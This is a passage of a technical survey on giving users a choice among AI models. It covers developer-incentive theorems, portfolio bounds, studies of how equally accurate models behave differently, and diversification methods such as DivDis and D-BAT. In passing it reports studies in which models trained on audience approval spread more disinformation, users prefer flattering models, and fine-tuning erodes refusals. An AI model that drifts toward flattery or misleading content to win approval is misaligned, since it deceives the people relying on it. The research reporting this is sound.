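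The developers must also respond to each other. In another of the paper's examples, a judge uses one model from a prosecutor, who values only convictions, and one from a defence lawyer, who values only acquittals. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. A correct verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one 1, and the two lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's. Each lawyer designs a model as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor's model reveals nothing, because a judge who knows only that most defendants are guilty will convict. The defence lawyer's model reports every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. If it reported any more of the guilty as innocent, the judge would stop believing it. Even with both models, the judge averages 1.67, instead of the 2 that would come from always reaching the correct verdict.

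This limits how far the theorem applies to menus of pretrained models. A collection of finished models doesn't change when users reject some of them. If one developer makes all the candidates, only that developer's utility enters the formula, so the condition holds only if its interests already nearly match the user's, whether it offers one model or six.

The user's ability to evaluate the models matters just as much. Suppose the user's estimate of each model's value can be wrong by up to $\eta$. A better model is then certain to win only if its lead exceeds $2\eta$, and the same proof gives a weaker guarantee of

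$$U^* - 2\max(\varepsilon, \eta).$$

If $\eta$ is 0.05, the doctor may see the honest model's 0.60 as 0.55 and the other model's 0.52 as 0.57. Developer B then gains nothing from honesty. Small errors do the user little harm, but large systematic errors are worse because they change what developers compete for. When users judge by a flawed proxy, they may not choose the aligned model, and people in experiments have sometimes preferred models that flatter them.

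*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) shows that competing for a fallible audience can make language models produce more harmful content. El and Zou had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained the models further on the winners. They used two training methods and checked for five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about a product. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the most extreme case, a model's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Both exceptions were social media posts by the other model, which won more often after training but spread less disinformation.

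Real people also preferred the trained pitches in the one case El and Zou checked, choosing them 520 times out of 925. They were choosing between messages rather than models, but a developer who trains for users' approval faces the same temptation.

Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. It assumes that developers find a game's equilibrium, which is very hard to compute, and that users draw correct conclusions from all of a model's output.

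### One menu for many users

The theorem concerns a single user, or many with identical goals. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends it to users who want different things. A version of the guarantee holds for each user separately if developers can offer each user a different model, but it can fail if everyone gets the same models.

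In one version of the counterexample, two users must each pick the right one of 100 options. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.02. Two developers know the answer. The first wants user 1 to be right but cares twice as much that user 2 abstains, and the second has the same preferences with the users swapped. With personal models, the first developer would inform user 1 and the second would inform user 2. With shared models, informing one user means informing both, so each developer prefers to reveal nothing. A blind guess is worth 0.01 on average, so both users abstain and get 0.02 instead of 1.

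Stricter conditions can restore the guarantee for shared models. Each developer's utility must be a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with no negative weights, so that no developer gains from a user's loss. There must also be a model that is best for every user at once, such as one that reveals all its information. Even then, adding a user can break the guarantee. In one example, the developer would rather keep the new user uninformed, and the original user's utility drops from 1 to 2/3.

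Collina and colleagues tested the stricter condition on survey answers, treating groups of Americans sorted by political ideology as the users. The theorem allows a loss of $2\varepsilon$ times a factor that measures how little weight the developers give to a user. With a single language model, the factor for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to over 10,000, depending on the model. Adding one or two more models cut it by orders of magnitude. A public menu offers every user the same fixed models, so diversity among developers matters even more there than in the single-user theorem.

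### How few models can serve every user

The second kind of guarantee concerns how many models a developer would need to cover the range of things users might want, when the developer doesn't know what they want. It does not involve developers' motives. In this research, a policy is a rule for acting, which may be a trained model, and a portfolio is a small set of policies to choose from.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study policies that affect several groups of people differently. Decision-makers may disagree about how to combine the groups' results into one score. The paper represents each view by a number $p$, which runs from minus infinity (only the worst-off group counts) to 1 (the plain average). A portfolio of policies is $\alpha$-approximate if, for every $p$, it contains a policy that achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the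 best possible score.

Suppose a clinic has three possible policies for two groups of patients.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |

Policy Z alone achieves at least 80% of the best score for every $p$. It falls to 80% for a decision-maker who cares only about the worst-off group, for whom Z scores 4 and Y scores 5. With both Y and Z on the menu, the guarantee rises to 92%. A menu with only X guarantees 40%.

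In general, the paper's algorithm needs a number of policies of order

$$\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. The number of groups doesn't appear in this bound. As $p$ rises, the best possible score can only rise, and by no more than a factor of $\kappa$. The algorithm starts at the low end with the best policy there, and adds a new one only when it can no longer be sure that the current policy achieves the share $\alpha$. By then the best possible score has grown by at least a fixed factor, and only a limited number of such steps fit within $\kappa$.

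In a simulation of disaster aid to 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, a single policy achieved at least 71% of the best score for every $p$ tested, a menu of two achieved 90% and a menu of four achieved 99.8%. Four policies picked at random achieved 61%. In a simulated taxi service, however, a menu of eight did worse than a menu of three (87% against 97%), probably because the training method did not always find the best policy.

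*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* varies only one number. Users of a chatbot may weigh several qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. For this case Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, prove that a portfolio can cover every possible weighting of $d$ qualities with at most

$$d\left(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

models. Here $\mu$ and $\alpha$ set the permitted shortfall, and smaller values mean a stricter guarantee. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, which allow a shortfall of 20% plus a fixed amount, the limit is about 560 models for two qualities and 232,000 for three. The bound in *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) also grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

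These are upper limits, and a real portfolio can be much smaller. The algorithm trains a new model only for weightings that the existing models do not provably cover, and then removes redundant models. It also spaces the weightings unevenly. On an even grid with steps of 0.1, a user who gives harmlessness a weight of 0.05 might get a model trained with 0.1, double the intended weight.

Kim and colleagues suggest offering the models as a menu of presets for users who cannot express their preferences as numerical weights. Someone who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness may ask for weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and still dislike the model they get. Users may find it easier to compare a few finished models than to choose the numbers.

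### Incentives and coverage

A coverage guarantee means a nearly ideal model is on the menu, but the user still has to find it. A clinic director who cares about the worst-off group but picks policy X gets 40% of what Y offers, even though Y was available. The guarantee also covers only qualities the developer listed and measured. If the developer didn't list confident guessing, every model in the portfolio may do it.

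The incentive guarantee does not require a list of qualities, because developers have a reason to find out what the user values. But it assumes that users choose accurately, and it holds only if the developers' biases offset one another. A single developer can therefore strengthen only the coverage guarantee by adding models to its own menu. Strengthening the incentive guarantee requires giving users access to rival developers with different interests, and a way to evaluate their models that those developers cannot easily game.

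## Measurements of how much equally accurate models differ

Offering users more models helps them only if the models behave differently. To measure the differences, researchers take models with similar scores on a standard test and give them stress tests, each of which checks one behaviour, such as recognising blurred pictures. Some studies compare models that differ only in their random seed, while others compare models with different network designs, pretraining data or developers.

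### Changing only the random seed

In a 2020 study, D'Amour and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

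The networks also disagreed more about unfamiliar pictures. Two of the networks gave different answers to 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which show familiar kinds of object in varied positions and settings, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Accuracy on ObjectNet varied more than chance would produce, so some networks were better than others. But the standard deviation was only 0.2 percentage points around an average of 26%, so a user who found the best of the 50 would have gained very little.

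Random seeds mattered more in language models. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model from Google, five times and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences about people in various professions, in which the grammar settles the answer but a model can also rely on stereotypes about who does which job. The correlation between a model's gender leaning and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. In a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Reliance on gender did not vary noticeably with accuracy, so an employer could pick one of the less stereotyped models without giving up accuracy.

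Models that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble each other in this respect, especially on the pronoun task. A developer who fine-tunes one pretrained model many times will therefore miss part of the available range.

The widest spread comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. On the standard test, MNLI, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93% of examples on average. The paper then tested the models on HANS, which catches models that only check whether two sentences share the same words. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

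Random guessing would score 50%, so even the best of the 100 models did poorly. A rough estimate from the spread of scores puts the best of ten models at about 50%. On some other constructions, the models barely differed. When the first sentence was passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor"), no model scored above 4%, so being able to choose among all 100 would not have helped a user who needed a model that handles passives.

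The 100 models seem to fall into two types. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues sorted them by whether one model's internal settings could be gradually changed into another's while performance stayed about the same. The two groups nearly matched those from sorting by success on HANS. A developer might therefore be able to offer one model of each type instead of 100, and perhaps find the types without a stress test.

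### What later seed studies found

Some of the variation between seeds is noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one language task. For the smaller model, the 15% of runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09% better than average on separate test data, so their high validation scores were mostly luck. The larger model's runs differed more in true accuracy, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller model.

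For pretraining, newer work suggests that a new seed usually changes little. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with up to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and found that training proceeded very consistently apart from a few outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how closely models from different seeds agree in predicting text. During training, the models' predictions became more alike, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again. This last stage was faster in larger models and never happened in the smallest. If this trend holds for today's much larger models, pretraining again with a new seed would cost a lot and produce nearly the same model.

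There are exceptions. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many model sizes the scores fell into a high group and a low group, so a model could succeed with one random seed and fail with another. Safety can also depend on the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly on the same data. In the most extreme case, its harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning made the model considerably more harmful with every seed, so even the least harmful version a user could have chosen was not safe.

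### Changing the network design and the pretraining

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared two modern designs of image network: ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that works up from small patches of a picture, and the Vision Transformer, which can relate distant parts of it from the start. Both models were publicly available, had been trained on labelled pictures, and scored 85.5% on ImageNet. When adapted to 19 other tasks, ConvNeXt averaged 71.0% and the Transformer 67.8%. ConvNeXt also coped better with changes in the size and resolution of pictures, while the Transformer relied more on an object's shape and less on its texture.

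Vishniakov and colleagues also tested versions of both designs trained with CLIP, a method that learns by matching pictures with captions. These models were less accurate than the others on ImageNet, scoring only 66% to 67%, but did better on sketches and artistic renditions. Vishniakov and colleagues recommend them for pictures that differ greatly from ImageNet's. A menu limited to models with nearly equal top scores on ImageNet would have left them out.

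Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues measured 326 public image models on nine qualities in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). Convolutional networks and Transformers of similar size had the same average accuracy, 81%. On corrupted pictures, such as ones with altered contrast, the Transformers kept 69% of their normal accuracy and the convolutional networks kept 62%. On pictures in unfamiliar styles, the Transformers kept 62% and the convolutional networks 54%.

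The training recipe could make a much bigger difference than the network's design. One set of models used a recipe with 600 passes through the training data. Their accuracy was 80%, not significantly different from the 79% that the same networks reached with standard training. But they kept only 6% of their accuracy on corrupted pictures, while the standard versions kept 50%. Under adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture designed to cause mistakes, they kept 47%, compared with 12% for the standard versions. These models are a poor choice for someone who expects poor cameras but might suit someone who expects attackers, and the accuracy scores don't show this difference.

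Hesse and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of pictures to estimate how often a model's decision depended on the object. The average was 93% for Transformers and 92% for convolutional networks. The herder with cows on sand would therefore gain much less from a choice between these two designs than from a choice between an animal classifier and a background classifier.

A model's architecture also doesn't reliably show how it will behave, so users need results for the specific model they are considering. In Vishniakov and colleagues' main comparison, the Transformers relied more on shape, but among the largest CLIP models, ConvNeXt relied on it more, by almost ten points. They also found that the ConvNeXt trained on labelled pictures was better calibrated than its Transformer counterpart, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, whereas Hesse and colleagues found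 that Transformers were slightly better calibrated on average.

Across the 326 models, most of the qualities improved with accuracy. A user may therefore gain more from a more accurate model than from choosing carefully among equally accurate ones. Even so, the five best models overall had different strengths. Hesse and colleagues combine the nine qualities into one score and let users set the weights, so a program can choose a model once a user knows which qualities matter. They warn that each measurement is only a proxy for the quality it represents.

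### Language models from different developers

Language models with similar scores often get different questions right. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers to the 12,032 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. Pairs of models that each scored above 60% disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions.

To see whether such disagreements matter in practice, Yang and Wang repeated two published studies, using language models instead of people to read the texts. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils. Eight models graded the pupils' essays, and all eight sets of grades showed that the programme helped. The estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human grades. If the human graders were right, every model underestimated the effect. The model whose grades correlated best with the human grades did not come closest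 to the original result.

The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. The original analysis found that it does. Some of the eight models reproduced this result, but two produced the opposite one. A researcher who tried all eight before choosing one could therefore select a model that gave the conclusion they preferred. Yang and Wang advise researchers to choose a model in advance where possible, and to repeat the main analysis with several others.

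Some of this disagreement reflects differences in interpretation rather than error. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 language models classify texts that people had also classified. In the more reliable of the studies it drew on, the models agreed with a human reader about 89% of the time when two people had agreed on the text, and 66% of the time when they had disagreed. The models also disagreed with each other much more about the texts that divided people. For those texts, a user who chooses a model is partly choosing an interpretation, and accuracy scores cannot show which interpretation the user should want.

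The differences between developers' models may be shrinking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Yang and Wang's figures come from models less capable than today's best, so a choice among today's best could offer less variety than those figures suggest.

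### Differences that appear only after further training

Many users train a model further after choosing it, for example on their company's documents. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether models that look the same at the point of choice stay the same afterwards. They took a partly trained language model with one billion parameters, OLMo-2-1B, and made six copies. Each copy read another 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about 1% of what the model had read before. The text came from a different source for each copy:

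- ordinary web text
- web text selected with a different filter
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text
- writing about how AI should behave
- safety text, with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts

All six copies then received the same fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, including some that trained them to refuse harmful requests. Afterward, they scored similarly. The copy trained on ordinary web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests, and the copy trained on safety text refused 88.2%. These two also differed by only about a point in following instructions and in general ability.

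Lu and colleagues next trained every copy to prefer the better answer in each of the same 60,000 pairs. This training did not target safety, but it made the copies refuse less often. The web and safety copies had looked alike at the point when a user would choose between them, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. On one set of harmful requests, the rates fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points.

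The web copy's refusal rate also fell more than the safety copy's under a different kind of training, which rewarded the models only for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It fell by 16.9 points, compared with 6.1 for the safety copy, although both learned the arithmetic equally well. In a second model family, Pythia, preference training lowered the refusal rate by 25.3 points in the web copy and 10.5 in the safety copy.

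The order of the text also mattered. Lu and colleagues gave two more copies the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. On the set of requests with the largest falls, the copy given the safety text last lost 34.8 points, and the copy given it first lost 50.7.

The six copies' refusal rates were close before preference training, but the differences among them were just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual threshold. These differences do not explain the result, because the safety copy started with a slightly lower refusal rate than the web copy. The models were also weak. They scored about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which is no better than guessing, so their equal scores on that test mean little.

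The effect depends on how much text the model has already been trained on. With the same 500 million tokens, the safety copy's advantage was 9.1 points when those tokens amounted to 1% of earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1% and about 0.5 points at 0.01%. For a model trained on four trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion, more than this study tested.

The safety copy refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on general ability, and an automated classifier rated its answers as at most slightly less harmful.

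### Choosing what to vary

The cheapest way to get varied answers from a language model is to give it different instructions, but this may achieve little. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) prompted models to imitate individual experts, using the experts' own writing, and the answers hardly varied. Answers differed much more between models from different providers than between models from the same provider, so the study used six models from six providers. Someone who assembles a menu from existing models can do the same without paying for any training.

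Fine-tuning a small model with a new seed takes little compute, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds for large models because of the compute required. Developers also can't control how a new seed will change a model's behaviour. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that none of five seeds was consistently best across a range of language tasks, so a developer can't assume that a seed that worked well on one task will work well on another.

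Users can see differences between seeds only if they test the abilities on which the seeds differ. In D'Amour and colleagues' BERT experiments, success on one stress test usually did little to predict success on another, and scores on HANS were almost unrelated to scores on the other tests. A user who checks that a model handles spelling mistakes therefore learns almost nothing about whether it can identify who visited whom in a sentence.

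Testing the models' present behaviour would not have shown users the difference that Lu and colleagues found. They recommend that developers publish the data a model was last trained on. A user could also run the planned training on a copy of each candidate and test the copies again. This is practical for a few small models but quickly becomes expensive with larger models or more candidates.

Users may not need a choice of models when the developer knows which behaviour they need. D'Amour and colleagues studied models that predict kidney injury from hospital records. These models relied partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's health, and how much they relied on it varied with the random seed. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day was just as accurate. A hospital that wants a model that ignores the time of day can ask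 for one instead of searching among seeds. Variety is more useful when nobody knows in advance which behaviour will matter, and developers can then train models to disagree instead of relying on chance to produce differences.

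## Experiments on training models to disagree

Diversification methods penalise candidate models during training for being alike. In some tests built around a strong spurious feature, this raised accuracy from little better than guessing to over 90%. The gains on ordinary photographs are often much smaller and depend on which unlabelled pictures and which pretrained network the developer uses.

### Penalising models that use the same features

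Teney and colleagues compare models through their input gradients, which measure how much a model's top score would change if each feature of the input changed slightly. Suppose a picture has only two features, the colour of the ground and the shape of the animal. A background classifier has a gradient like (1, 0), and an animal classifier (0, 1). The dot product of two gradients, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, is 1 for two background classifiers and 0 for one of each.

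The method trains all the models at once to minimise

$$\sum_i R(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(x_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(x_k),$$

where $R(g_i)$ is the training loss of model $i$, $x_k$ is a training example as processed by a shared network, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The labels fix each model's answers at the training examples, but not how those answers change as the input moves away from them. Models with different gradients therefore diverge more and more on unfamiliar inputs.

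Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph. All four parts predicted the label in training, but only one did in each test. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best model in each collection.

| Part that predicts the label | 32 ordinary models | 96 models with the penalty | Model trained with only this part informative |
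|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 |
| House number | 50.0 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Clothing | 51.2 | 71.7 | 77.4 |
| Photograph | 50.1 | 61.7 | 68.7 |

The ordinary models differed only in their random seeds, and all of them relied on the digit. The penalty produced models that used each of the other parts, though getting a model to use the hardest part required a large collection of models. With eight models instead of 96, the best accuracy on the photograph was 55.8%.

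The gains were smaller on more realistic pictures. In one test, the models had to recognise activities in new settings, such as climbing on ice after training on pictures of climbing on rock. The best of 64 models got 67.1% right with the penalty and 64.9% without it. In another test, the models had to recognise objects in a visual style they hadn't seen in training, such as paintings, and the penalty raised the best model's accuracy from 82.9% to 84.2% on average.

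These figures assume a perfect choice of model, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best one. They deliberately leave the real choice to a later step, which could be an expert inspecting the models. To check that the best model on paintings was not just lucky, they tested it on a separate collection of pictures. It beat the best ordinary model there too, scoring 79.7 against 74.6 on a scale where guessing gives 50.

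### Comparing answers on unlabelled pictures

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis. It compares candidates on unlabelled pictures from the place of use. One large network, the backbone, turns each picture into a list of features, and several small networks, the heads, turn those features into answers. Each head is a candidate. Training minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i D(f_i).$$

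Here $L$ is a head's loss on the labelled pictures. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. $D$ measures how far a head's proportions of "cow" and "camel" answers are from those the developer expects.

Suppose the unlabelled pictures show cows and camels on grass and on sand, with all four combinations equally common. Two background classifiers always agree, so their mutual information is one bit. A background classifier and an animal classifier have a mutual information of zero. A head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer also gets the one-bit penalty, which is right because it still relies on the same feature. A head could bring the mutual information to zero by calling every unlabelled animal a cow, but $D$ penalises that.

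After training, there are three ways to pick a head. A program can request labels for the pictures on which the heads disagree most, which took only one label in the test with digits and photographs. It can instead request labels for random pictures, which takes more labels but lets someone do the labelling in advance. Or a person can compare the heads' heat maps on the original training pictures, which requires no new labels.

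Lee and colleagues show heat maps for one training image from that test. Both heads gave the same answer, but one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the photograph. Someone who knows that the photograph matters could therefore pick the right head from this one image. This is an illustration rather than an experiment with human choosers, so it doesn't show whether people generally read heat maps correctly.

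### Results with a perfect spurious feature

A common test is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Normally, 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions, so the background predicted every training label. They measured worst-group accuracy, using two heads or models for each method.

DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Picking the better of the two ordinary models instead of combining them gave only 36.0%. Choosing between models therefore helped very little until training had made them different. Lee and colleagues' version of the gradient penalty did no better, at 33.4%. However, it also used only two models, and Teney and colleagues had found that larger collections work better.

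With only four labelled pictures from the new conditions, DivDis also beat two methods that used 128 such pictures for further training.

Camelyon17 is a more practical test, in which models look for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training labels. DivDis got 90.4% right, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. DivDis did badly on a set of celebrity portraits, where its accuracy on the worst subgroup was 55.0%. An existing method reached 81.1% there, but only when its developers could tune it with labels for each subgroup.

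### Training one model against another

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train complete models one after another. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first model in the ordinary way. The second must fit the same labels but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled pictures. For a task with two possible answers, the penalty on each picture is

$$-\ln\left(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\right),$$

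where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first model gives to answer 0, and so on. If both models are 90% sure of "cow", the penalty is 1.71. If one is 90% sure of "cow" and the other 90% sure of "camel", it is 0.20.

When the first model relies on the background, training the second to disagree with it pushes the second to rely on the animal. For a cow on sand, the first model answers "camel", so the second has to answer "cow" to disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that in a simple case with two equally predictive features, the second model will use the feature that the first ignored. The proof requires unlabelled examples in which the two features occur in new combinations.

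On Camelyon17, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital, and reached 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different hospital. The second result is more comparable to DivDis's 90.4%, so the two methods did about equally well.

The choice of unlabelled pictures mattered more in a test that paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks. Ordinary training gave 50.0% accuracy, the same as guessing. D-BAT reached 73.3% when the unlabelled photographs also showed cars and trucks, but only 58.0% when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

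Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a bad choice of unlabelled data can create a new shortcut. If all the unlabelled pictures came from night-time cameras, for example, the second model could agree with the first on daytime pictures and disagree with it on night-time ones, without learning anything about animals.

Training separate models also takes more computation than adding heads, and *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) describes the existing approach as computationally demanding. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proves that two related training objectives are not Bayes consistent, so minimising them does not guarantee the greatest possible disagreement. The proof covers methods for estimating a model's error, not D-BAT itself.

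### How the unlabelled pictures change the result

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested how far DivDis and D-BAT depend on the conditions of the original experiments. They describe a set of pictures by its spurious ratio, the share of pictures on which the spurious rule $h$ gives the same answer as the true rule $h^*$:

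$$r = \Pr[h(x) = h^*(x)].$$

In the cow and camel example, the ratio is 1 if every animal stands on its usual ground, 0.5 if the ground is random, and 0 if every animal stands on the wrong ground.

D-BAT penalises agreement, so it works best at a ratio of 0, where the animal classifier disagrees with the background classifier on every picture. At 0.5, the two agree on half of the pictures, and D-BAT penalises the animal classifier for those correct answers. DivDis works best at 0.5, where the two classifiers' answers are independent. At 0, their answers are always opposite, so DivDis penalises the animal classifier as if it were a copy of the background classifier.

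On images that paired digits and photographs, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the ratio moved away from each method's best value. Neither a different penalty strength nor more candidates made up for the loss. At a ratio of 1, both methods were no better than guessing because the unlabelled images no longer separated the two rules.

Developers often won't know the ratio, because calculating it requires the missing labels. If a herder's cattle only occasionally cross sand, the herder's camera images may have a ratio of 0.9 or more, which suits neither method.

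The choice of pretrained network also mattered. Benoit and colleagues tried a range of architectures and pretraining methods on Waterbirds without exceptions and on Office-Home, a set of pictures of household and office items in several styles. The second-best network did 10 to 20 points worse than the best, and no network was best on both datasets. A high ImageNet score did not predict good results, as the network with the highest score did much worse than the best network in every case. With its second-best network, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49% on Waterbirds without exceptions, far below the 82% that Lee and colleagues had reported.

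The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues used D-BAT to train a simple network and a convolutional network on the same labelled pictures, with two different sets of unlabelled ones. With one set, the simple network reached 89% accuracy and the convolutional network 57%. With the other, they reached 55% and 77%. A developer therefore can't choose the network before collecting the unlabelled pictures.

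### What a chooser cannot repair

Benoit and colleagues assumed a chooser who always picks the best available candidate. The losses they measured therefore come entirely from the candidate set, and better heat maps or more labels could not have reduced them.

Adding candidates did not solve this. With the second-best network on Waterbirds without exceptions, D-BAT's best candidate had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether the set contained two, three, four or five candidates. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. The results on Office-Home were similar, and DivDis got worse with sets as large as 64.

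Part of the reason may be that some tasks have only two possible answers. If one model answers "cow" and another "camel", a third has to agree with one of them. This can't explain the result on Office-Home, which has 65 categories. Teney and colleagues did benefit from larger collections of models, but they used a different penalty, and their collages contained four features to find.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone does little to guarantee that any candidate is accurate. For $n$ new pictures and two possible answers, there can be $2n-1$ candidates such that any two agree on at most half of the pictures and none gets more than half right. For example, if two new pictures both show cows, three candidates could answer "cow, camel", "camel, cow" and "camel, camel". Any two of them agree on at most one picture, and none gets both right.

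Training enough candidates to cover every possible pattern of answers is impractical, because 100 pictures with two possible answers each have about $10^{30}$ patterns. Success with two candidates therefore depends on the network's inductive bias, which must make the useful alternative one of the easiest to learn. Benoit and colleagues suggest building each candidate from a different architecture and pretraining method, so that the whole set does not depend on one bias. This would make diversification more like offering a choice of separately pretrained models.

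### Concept extrapolation

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have proposed a similar procedure for goals. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an AI trained on videos of happy people. Its training is consistent with two goals, making people happy and producing videos of happy people, and a powerful system might pursue the second. Armstrong proposes concept extrapolation, in which the system generates several possible interpretations of its goal when features that used to occur together no longer do.

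Armstrong believes that real human happiness would be one of the simpler candidates to find, but says this is unproven. One can also construct cases where the approach fails because there are too many candidates and a wrong choice does too much harm.

*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, shows what such a choice could look like to a user. They recreated an old story about a military network that was supposed to detect tanks but had learned to detect the weather. Their training pictures showed tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and a pretrained image model fine-tuned on them relied on brightness. Their program then produced a second classifier and displayed the unlabelled pictures on which the two disagreed most, and two of these pictures were enough to see which classifier was detecting tanks.

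This kind of display is easier to use than a heat map, because the user only has to recognise a tank. But it shows the most extreme disagreements, and a classifier that is right about those can still fail on less obvious pictures. Leask and colleagues give no accuracy figures and did not test the display on users.

Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong works, also released a benchmark called HappyFaces. Each picture shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled pictures, the word always matches the expression. The task is to produce one classifier for the word and one for the expression, using unlabelled pictures, some of which have a word that conflicts with the expression. The mix rate is the share of these pictures that conflict, which is 1 minus the spurious ratio.

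Aligned AI's own method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%. It averaged 0.903 across mix rates from 0% to 30%, the range where DivDis has trouble. Scores up to 0.75 mean little, since two copies of a word classifier would reach 0.75 by classifying every word and half of the expressions correctly.

One reader objected that the benchmark amounts to a clustering problem. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, use the labelled pictures to identify two of those groups, and then work out both classifiers. The same reader suggested that preparing for every possible split may require more than two classifiers.

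Armstrong makes a related point in the interview, using an image of one handwritten zero above another. People see the upper and lower digits as two features, but a network could classify the image by any single curve of either digit. Which features training can separate depends on the unlabelled data. Images with a zero above a one separate the upper digit from the lower because the two give different answers, while images with mismatched halves of digits would separate other features. Whoever collects the unlabelled images therefore helps decide what users can choose between.

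### Disagreeing only where it makes sense

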